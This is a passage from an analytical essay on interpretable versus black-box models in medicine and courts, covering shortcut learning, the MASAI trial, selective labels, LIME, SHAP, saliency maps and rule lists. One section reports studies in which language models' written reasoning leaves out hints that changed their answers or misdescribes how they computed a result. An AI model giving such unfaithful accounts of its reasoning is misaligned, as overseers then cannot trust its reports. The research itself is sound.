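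One network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The team had labelled 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When the team tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

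A network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image even without it.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built training sets in which they set each hospital's rate. When both rates were 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

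Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily help. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of the scanner helped predict the diagnosis.

The Indiana results are imprecise, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals' data also did better in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital's data, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. So with the original data, the shortcut may have inflated the test score more than it harmed the network's performance. The test score of 0.931 would still have badly misled a hospital that relied on it.

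Covid-19 produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many developers had taken their Covid images from one source and their healthy images from another, so any difference between the sources would separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. When the researchers trained networks in the same way, they obtained AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

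DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left-right markers, arrows, image edges and shoulders. To confirm that the markers affected the output, they swapped the markers between a Covid image and a healthy one. In one example, the swap cut the network's odds of Covid by a factor of about 280, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

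They concluded that hospitals should not deploy such models without explanations. Their results partly support the opposing view, since ordinary testing at new hospitals had already exposed the failure, and the explanations then helped to find the cause. A logistic regression trained on the same pixels lost just as much accuracy elsewhere, so using a simpler model did not solve the problem.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports more mixed results for a later Covid network, whose saliency maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas along with monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The maps cannot show how much the network depended on each.

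Some shortcuts would go undetected even if a network were tested on old images from ten new hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that this could work on stored X-rays everywhere and then fail in an emergency department, where the patient who most needs a diagnosis has no tube yet. If Covid is more common in one sex at every hospital, a network can also gain accuracy by inferring the patient's sex. A trial with new, untreated patients would probably reveal the reliance on tubes, but a doctor who could see what the network relied on might find it before any patient was at risk.

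### Thai clinics and Swedish mammograms

A model that works well in the laboratory can also fail under the conditions of a clinic. Beede and colleagues studied a system in Thailand that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system had outperformed expert eye doctors during development, but Grote reports that it could not grade many of the images in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

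This case is a poor argument for interpretability, though Grote uses it against London. The problem was dark photographs, which an interpretable model would also have received. The case does support testing systems where people will use them, which London also wants.

Much better evidence has since come from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening with neural-network software whose calculations radiologists cannot follow. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the software group, the software determined whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis covered 53,043 women in the software group and 52,872 in the comparison group.

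The trial's main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

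ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the main result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial did not establish a reduction. Its best estimate was 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the software was not more than 20% worse, and they succeeded narrowly.

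This is still the kind of evidence that London asked for. In a large trial, an opaque system did at least as well as the usual practice on an outcome that matters to patients, with much less work. It would be unreasonable to withhold such a system from Swedish women just because nobody can explain its scores. However, the trial tested the software together with radiologists, and at least one of them still read every mammogram, so it provides little evidence about software that works alone. It also did not compare the software with an interpretable alternative, so it cannot show that the opacity was worth accepting.

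### How far the drug analogy goes

Grote mainly objects that results for models generalize less well than results for drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant kinds of patients, doctors often assume that the drug will have a similar effect elsewhere, though philosophers dispute how safe that assumption is. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras, label data differently or treat different patients. The X-ray studies support this. On this view, MASAI justifies using the software in Swedish screening and gives other countries a reason to run their own tests.

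Those local tests don't have to involve interpretability, and Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. London's proposals include independent testing and continuous monitoring. But a hospital cannot afford to run a trial with 100,000 patients each time it buys a scanner, and if its staff can inspect the model, they might learn which changes are likely to matter.

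Grote also argues that a model's good average performance is weak evidence of how it will perform for one patient. This is true, but it is equally true of drugs and of interpretable models. However, a doctor can sometimes see that an interpretable model doesn't account for something important about the patient, such as a rare disease, whereas with a black box the doctor knows only that the model is usually right.

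He still worries that reliabilism leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model. They cannot tell when to overrule it, patients lose someone to discuss the decision with, and junior doctors may never develop their own judgement. The Swedish radiologists did keep reading the images, so deference is not inevitable. But a radiologist can check a mammogram directly, while a doctor has no such check on a model that predicts kidney failure from hundreds of entries in a patient's record.

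Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate model does not necessarily improve patients' health. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it, and clinicians do not treat a program's advice like their own judgement or a colleague's. Some reject an algorithm that would improve their decisions, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Research has found this aversion most often among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who consider the algorithm opaque. A less accurate model that clinicians use could therefore help more patients than a more accurate one that they ignore.

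Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians do not always want maximum accuracy. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a tool that would only point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge for themselves. Hatherley and colleagues think developers should take such preferences seriously, even if they are prejudices, because an unused system has no benefits.

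Hatherley and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who would choose a model by its accuracy on stored data, but a weaker one against London, who also wants trials that measure patients' health. The results of such trials also depend on how clinicians respond to the model. If the Swedish radiologists in MASAI had ignored the software, the trial would probably have found no gain in detection. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even the most accurate medical systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients, but MASAI has since weakened that point for breast screening. They object to a blanket preference for accuracy, not to all black boxes. Since London objects only to a blanket preference for simplicity, he and they might well agree about any particular hospital.

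### Bail and parole

Reliabilism depends on finding out whether the model was right. In breast screening, this is possible for nearly everyone, because women with a suspicious mammogram have further tests, and if screening misses a cancer in the others, it is usually found later. In pretrial decisions, it is possible only for defendants the judge releases, when the court can learn whether the person commits a new offence, or at least whether the police make an arrest. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

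Suppose a tool rates 1,000 defendants as high-risk. Judges release 300 of them, and 90 of those reoffend, which is 30%. The other 700 stay in jail. If none of them would have reoffended, the rate for the whole group is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. If all of them would have, it is 790 in 1,000, or 79%. The 30% figure is correct for the whole group only if the released defendants were typical of it, but judges try to release the people least likely to reoffend.

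Now suppose the tool rates another 1,000 defendants as low-risk, and judges release 950, of whom 95 reoffend. If all 1,000 had been released, between 9.5% and 14.5% would have reoffended. The tool's record is therefore least informative about the people it might help to keep in jail, though it is fairly informative about those whom judges release anyway.

Everyone can see a risk tool's mistake when a defendant with a low score commits a serious crime after release, but no one can see it when a harmless defendant with a high score stays in jail, so experience does not correct that kind of error. A history of successful use, one of Durán and Jongsma's conditions, could therefore look better as judges followed the tool more closely. In a footnote, they describe COMPAS as a highly accurate system that has had a bad influence on judges, but that accuracy is based on outcomes for people who were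 free to reoffend.

Parole records have the same gap, because a prisoner who is refused parole cannot reoffend in the community while still in prison. If boards release certain prisoners only under strict supervision, and the supervision works, those prisoners will also look safer in the records than they are, much like the patients with asthma.

A randomised trial could fill part of the gap without releasing anyone at random. A court could show judges the score in half of all cases, chosen by lottery, and compare detentions and new offences between the two groups. If both were lower with the score, the tool would have improved on usual practice. If detentions were higher and offences lower, researchers could estimate how many offences each additional detention prevented. They would still learn nothing about defendants whom judges detain with or without the score.

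Reliabilism therefore applies only partly to courts. It can support testing how judges use a score, but it gives little reason for confidence in the score itself for the people at greatest risk of losing their liberty. It may also have less public support in courts than in healthcare. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

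An interpretable model does not supply the missing outcomes either. If judges release defendants with a drug problem only when a relative promises to look after them, a model may learn that drug problems lower the risk. A lawyer could spot this odd weight in a readable formula and ask where it came from. But if the distorted weight had the expected sign and was only too large, it would look reasonable, and neither the formula nor the court's records would show that it was wrong.

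## Explaining a black box after training

A hospital or court that keeps a black box can use post-hoc methods to get some explanation of its outputs. Most of these methods explain one prediction at a time. The most popular kind is feature attribution, which scores each input's importance to that prediction. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% reported using it, and together they named 16 different techniques.

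LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are forms of feature attribution. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change that would have led to a different output.

### LIME

A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. To explain one prediction, the software goes through five steps:

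1. It describes the case in units that a person can understand, such as the words in a document or patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It scores how closely each copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum of a few units to the outputs, counting errors on close copies more heavily.

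The last two steps amount to solving this problem:

*choose the simple model g that minimises: sum over copies of closeness × (black box's output − g's output)² + complexity of g*

The weights in *g* are the explanation. Grote imagines a model that predicts a high risk of kidney failure for an intensive care patient. LIME might attribute 25% of the prediction to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys normally remove).

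To check LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to readable models that used at most ten words to classify a product review. They could see which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them. This check isn't possible on a black box, because nobody can see which words it uses. If a black box's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well. The result also depends on which randomly altered copies of the case the software generates, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

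### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. The software reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. Because the changes depend on the order, it averages them over all possible orders.

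A hypothetical model predicts the risk of rearrest from age and prior arrests. For one defendant, it predicts a risk of 0.10 given neither fact, 0.20 given only age, 0.40 given only prior arrests and 0.60 given both.

| Order | Change from age | Change from priors |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Priors first | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

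Added to the starting value of 0.10, the two SHAP values give the prediction of 0.60. For any number of inputs, the value of input *i* is:

*φᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]*

Here *n* is the total number of inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group *S*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

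Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only SHAP has three properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing a prediction among its inputs, but it does not show that a doctor or judge needs this kind of explanation.

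SHAP's division of the prediction among features also hides interactions between them. Age alone raises this defendant's predicted risk by 0.10 and priors alone raise it by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.50. SHAP splits the extra 0.10 equally, giving age 0.15 and priors 0.35. Someone who sees only those two values cannot tell that the model adds risk for the combination of youth and a long record.

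Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to average the model's output over the values that input might have had. A common shortcut is to treat the inputs as independent, but the software may then run the model on unlikely combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 prior arrests. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so the software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the groups.

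### Saliency maps

Saliency maps do for images roughly what LIME and SHAP do for tables and text. The version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label, such as "pneumonia", would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The software calculates this for every pixel and shows the largest values as bright spots on the image.

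Raw gradients often look noisy, so researchers have devised many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions. Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network.

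Rudin objects that a saliency map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted region. She prints two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the explanation and the network look better than they are.

### Counterfactual explanations

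In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, challenge it or get a better one next time. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000.

To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered version of the case:

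*find the x′ that minimises: λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance between x and x′*

The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the desired one. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. With this measure, the program tends to change only one or two inputs, which makes the explanation simpler.

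They tried the method on a neural network that was small but still had 941 weights. It predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The program looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For the three white students they list, it changed only the exam score. For the two Black students, it also changed their race to white. This showed, without anyone examining the weights, that the predictions depended on race.

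A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would alter the model's output, but the same change may not alter the real outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour could lower the predicted risk but leave the condition unchanged. The difference matters little to a loan applicant, who only needs to change the bank's decision, but it could badly mislead a doctor choosing a treatment.

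### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin's best-known argument against post-hoc explanation has four steps:

1. A perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary.
2. An explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. The user cannot know whether it is wrong in the case at hand.
4. The user therefore cannot trust the explanation and, by extension, cannot trust the black box.

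The inventors of these methods accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aim only for an explanation that is faithful for inputs close to the case being explained.

The first two steps work if an explanation is a second model that imitates the first, which is how Rudin defines the word, but they do not work for counterfactuals. "You would have got the loan with £45,000" is one fact about the bank's model, and the bank can confirm it by running the model again. The statement can be entirely true even though the bank still needs the model for every other applicant. Exactly calculated SHAP values are also true, as averages of the model's outputs, though like counterfactuals they are incomplete.

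Rudin would call most such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they describe how outputs vary with inputs and not how the model calculates those outputs. The new names would prevent some mistakes, but by proposing them she also concedes that the summaries can be accurate.

The third step is only partly right. Software can run both the imitation and the black box on the doctor's current patient and warn the doctor if their outputs differ. But even if the outputs agree, the imitation may have based its answer on different inputs from those the black box used. The user cannot see that error, and it is the one that matters to someone who wants reasons.

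Rudin concludes that nobody could trust an explanation model that agreed with the black box 90% of the time. This is reasonable for a defendant but too broad for a developer looking for faults. If a court gave reasons to 1,000 defendants and 100 of the explanations were false, no defendant could safely base an appeal on theirs. But if 90 of 100 explanations show that an X-ray model relies on a metal marker, the other ten hardly matter to the developer.

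Distrust of an explanation carries over to the model only if the explanation was the main reason for trusting the model. The Swedish radiologists did not need an explanation because they had a randomised trial to rely on. Courts have less independent evidence because they do not know what the people they detain would have done if released, so Rudin's conclusion is stronger for courts.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

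Rudin's main example of an unfaithful explanation is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race, age and criminal history among its inputs. Race made a difference even after the model controlled for age and criminal history, and according to Rudin, ProPublica then accused COMPAS of depending on race.

An invented case shows why this inference would be a mistake. Suppose a secret formula adds two points for unemployment and never receives the defendant's race. Among defendants with the same age and record, half of the Black defendants and a quarter of the white ones are unemployed, so the Black defendants score half a point higher on average. An outsider without employment data who fits a model to age, record and race will find that being Black adds half a point. The outsider's model describes the average scores correctly, but "you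 scored higher because you are Black" is a false account of how the formula works.

COMPAS uses information that ProPublica lacked, such as answers about work and schooling. Rudin adds that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear model could also attribute part of age's effect to race. She concludes that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, though she does not claim to have proved it.

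ProPublica's case is stronger than this example suggests. Its reporters told readers that race was not one of the questions in COMPAS. Their linear model described a real pattern, in which Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar ages and records. Their best-known finding did not depend on that model. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Anyone can check this from the scores and outcomes without knowing the formula. People still dispute whether this difference makes the scores unfair, and Rudin's point about explanations does not settle the question.

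Even a correct attribution to race can be hard to interpret. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to race only because this cancels race-related variation in another input, as the blood pressure model did with age. They therefore argue that a high importance score does not show that the model "uses" race. But if changing the recorded race alone would change the model's score, the model does use race in that sense.

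### Destroying what the network learned

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez's co-author Kim, tested this in two ways.

One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The new network could memorise the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. For example, if a map stays the same when the network is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

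Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so a person looking at the map might have noticed nothing wrong. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without any access to the network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

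*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the finding that guided backpropagation fails the sanity checks. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The result therefore depends partly on the images. Even a clear pass shows only that a map changes with the network, since nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

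In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, tested eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. Every method failed at least one of their four criteria.

One criterion was whether the map highlighted the diseased area marked on each X-ray in the collection. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.224 for collapsed lungs, while a network trained to outline them scored 0.404. The researchers also used the average of all the marked areas as a fixed map, the same for every patient. It scored 0.142, as good as or better than most of the saliency maps. For pneumonia, the fixed map beat seven of the eight methods.

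When Arun and colleagues randomised the weights, five methods failed on collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. XRAI, which had located disease best, failed on both. Guided backpropagation passed on both, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found that it failed. This difference supports the view that the test's result depends on the images. For the remaining criteria, Arun and colleagues compared maps from separately trained networks, and for most methods the maps differed noticeably.

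These results are stronger evidence against using the maps to find disease than against the maps' faithfulness to the network. If a network relies on a metal marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score badly for missing the lung. Two networks may also give different maps because they compute differently. Arun and colleagues know that saliency maps were not designed to locate disease, but they tested the maps on this task because medical researchers use them for it. They sensibly advise hospitals that want to locate disease to use a network trained to do so.

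### When methods disagree

A user who doubts one explanation can try another method, but the two often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models as part of their work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a case where a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal according to one method but made refusal less likely according to another.

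Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on seven facts about 4,937 defendants, including age, race and number of prior offences, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high or low risk. They explained its predictions with six methods and compared the methods in pairs. In ten of the 15 pairs, the two methods tended to rank the seven inputs in opposite orders for several defendants. LIME and SHAP agreed much better on photographs, when both worked with large patches of the image.

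In a further study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations of this network. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had chosen the pairs to cover different levels of agreement, so this is not an estimate of how often explanations disagree in practice. When the participants had to choose between explanations, many picked a favourite method or did not know what to do. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate such explanations to hide a model's use of race.

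Two explanations of the same prediction can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model's predicted risk falls by one percentage point for every year of age, and the average defendant is 35. For a 35-year-old defendant, SHAP gives age a value of zero, because it measures how far the defendant's age moves the prediction from the average. The gradient gives age a value of minus one percentage point per year, because it measures how the prediction changes with age. A judge would be wrong to conclude from the SHAP value of zero that the model ignores age.

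### A limit on what SHAP can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, again including Kim, proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that there is no general way to fix this kind of misreading. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

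A SHAP value doesn't show whether a prediction would rise or fall if the input changed. In a model with one input, the SHAP value is the prediction for a person minus the average prediction. Suppose two models use only age, and both predict a risk of 0.30 for a 30-year-old and an average risk of 0.20 over everyone. Age then has a SHAP value of +0.10 for that person in both models, even though the predicted risk around age 30 could be rising with age in one and falling in the other.

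The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided that they are flexible enough to take almost any shape away from the case in question. Ordinary neural networks are. For any two ways in which a model might behave near a case, there are models that behave in those ways and have the same attribution for the input. Someone who tries to tell the two kinds apart from the attribution alone faces this limit:

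*specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1*

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for one kind of model, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate for the other. Answering by coin toss also gives two rates that add up to 1.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The image results may understate how well the methods work, because the researchers asked about single pixels and a doctor would ask about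 regions.

People do draw the inferences the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

Their alternative is to ask a precise question and run the model many times. With ten inputs, about 20,000 runs can show whether changing them by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test raises no false alarms and catches over 90% of real effects, as long as the output cannot jump too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the user needs access to the model, which a defendant facing a secret formula does not have. Still, the method gives a dependable answer while treating the model as a black box, and Rudin's argument does not rule out post-hoc answers of this narrow kind.

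### The defence of approximations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that explanations only approximate a black box. It argues that approximations can still improve people's functional understanding of the system, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy depends on experiments with clinicians, but the other two can be examined here.

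Functional understanding means knowing how a system behaves without knowing its inner workings. Ribeiro and colleagues found evidence that approximations can provide this understanding. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

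In another experiment, they compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on held-back posts from the original discussion groups and the second scored 88.6%, but on new web pages the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had learned to rely on irrelevant words from the post headers, such as "Posting". After seeing explanations, most people without training in machine learning picked the better classifier, even though the worse one had scored higher on the usual accuracy test.

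Both experiments used gross faults that a single highlighted patch or word could reveal. They show that an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful, but not that LIME would reveal a subtle fault, such as slightly too much weight on an ordinary symptom.

A critic can reply that people only feel they understand. Boris Babic, a philosopher and lawyer, and his colleagues called this "ersatz understanding" in an article in *Science*, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They also warned that changing a few pixels can produce a conflicting explanation. The students who spotted the snow could now predict the classifier's mistakes, but a doctor who finds a list of symptoms reassuring may not have gained anything.

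In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76.5% of practitioners said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately. But 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. People who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

Suppose a model rates a patient at high risk of kidney failure, and the explanation lists high creatinine. A doctor can properly cite creatinine as a reason for treatment, because it is a recognised warning sign, even if the model arrived at its score in another way. The explanation has then prompted the doctor's own judgement. If the doctor instead says that the model predicted a high risk because of the creatinine, that is a claim about the model, and its reliability depends on how faithfully the explanation describes the model. Explanations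 therefore justify decisions best when the doctor could have reached the decision from the patient's record, and worst when the model is supposed to detect something the doctor can't.

### Written reasoning from language models

Hospitals and courts cannot simply choose an interpretable alternative to a language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they note that nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent of many modern models. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Their list of these methods includes chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out in words.

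This reasoning differs from a LIME explanation because the model usually writes it before the answer and may use it to reach that answer. It can still leave out what mattered most. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

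Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the school method of carrying the one. That method would also have given the right answer, but it was not the one the researchers found inside the network.

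These results come from older models and artificial tests, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems in hospitals. But they show that fluent, sensible reasoning can be unfaithful. A doctor who reads a language model's reasons for a diagnosis can check whether they are medically sound, but usually cannot tell whether the model acted on them. The most direct way to check is to trace the computation inside the network, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and concludes that methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do.

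## Models built to be understood

Developers build inherently interpretable models by limiting the kinds of model that training can produce. The main kinds for structured data are rule lists, scoring systems and additive models, and the best-known kind for images is the prototype network.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one fits. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest came from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). They trained it on the Florida records that ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. A lawyer who finds this cutoff arbitrary can point to the rule that causes it.

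CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

*share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules*

The final "everyone else" line doesn't count as a rule. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets the price of each rule. Suppose one list has three rules and a 34% error rate, and another has eight rules and a 32% error rate:

| | Three rules | Eight rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
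| λ = 0.01 | 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 | 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 | Three rules |
| λ = 0.002 | 0.34 + 0.006 = 0.346 | 0.32 + 0.016 = 0.336 | Eight rules |

The five extra rules remove two percentage points of error, or 0.4 points each, so the longer list scores better whenever λ, the penalty per rule, is below 0.004. The right value of λ depends on how much a shorter list is worth to the people who will use it, which can't be determined from the data.

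The best list is hard to find because there are so many candidates. CORELS starts from a set of ready-made conditions, such as "more than three prior offences". With 100 conditions, there are nearly a million possible lists of three rules and about nine billion lists of five. Older programs add whichever condition looks best at each step instead of searching for the best combination. Rudin complains that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

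CORELS can discard most lists without testing them. The first rule that fits a case decides its classification, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose λ, the penalty per rule, is 0.01 and the best (lowest) score so far is 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 36% of all cases, every list that begins with those rules will score at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS can drop them all at once. It continues until it has tested or ruled out every list, which proves that no list made from the given conditions scores better.

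This proof covers only the training data, the available conditions and the chosen λ, so it does not guarantee good predictions for new defendants. But if the best list performs badly, developers know from the proof that the search did not cause the problem, and that they need to allow more rules or find better inputs.

Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy on these lists. The rules are not causal, and the formula weights every error equally. Wrongly predicting that a harmless person will be arrested counts as much as missing someone who will be, though a court may consider one of these mistakes much worse.

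### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk estimate. People made such systems by hand long before machine learning. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. The system was not fair just because anyone could see what it counted.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), learns the points from data:

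*choose small whole-number points that minimise: average logistic loss + C × number of items with non-zero points*

The logistic loss depends on the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gives someone a 73.1% risk of arrest, the loss is 0.31 if they are arrested and 1.31 if they are not. The loss is largest for confident mistakes, so a program that minimizes it tends to keep predicted risks close to the real rates.

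Rudin's example predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Ustun and Rudin trained it on 22,530 records:

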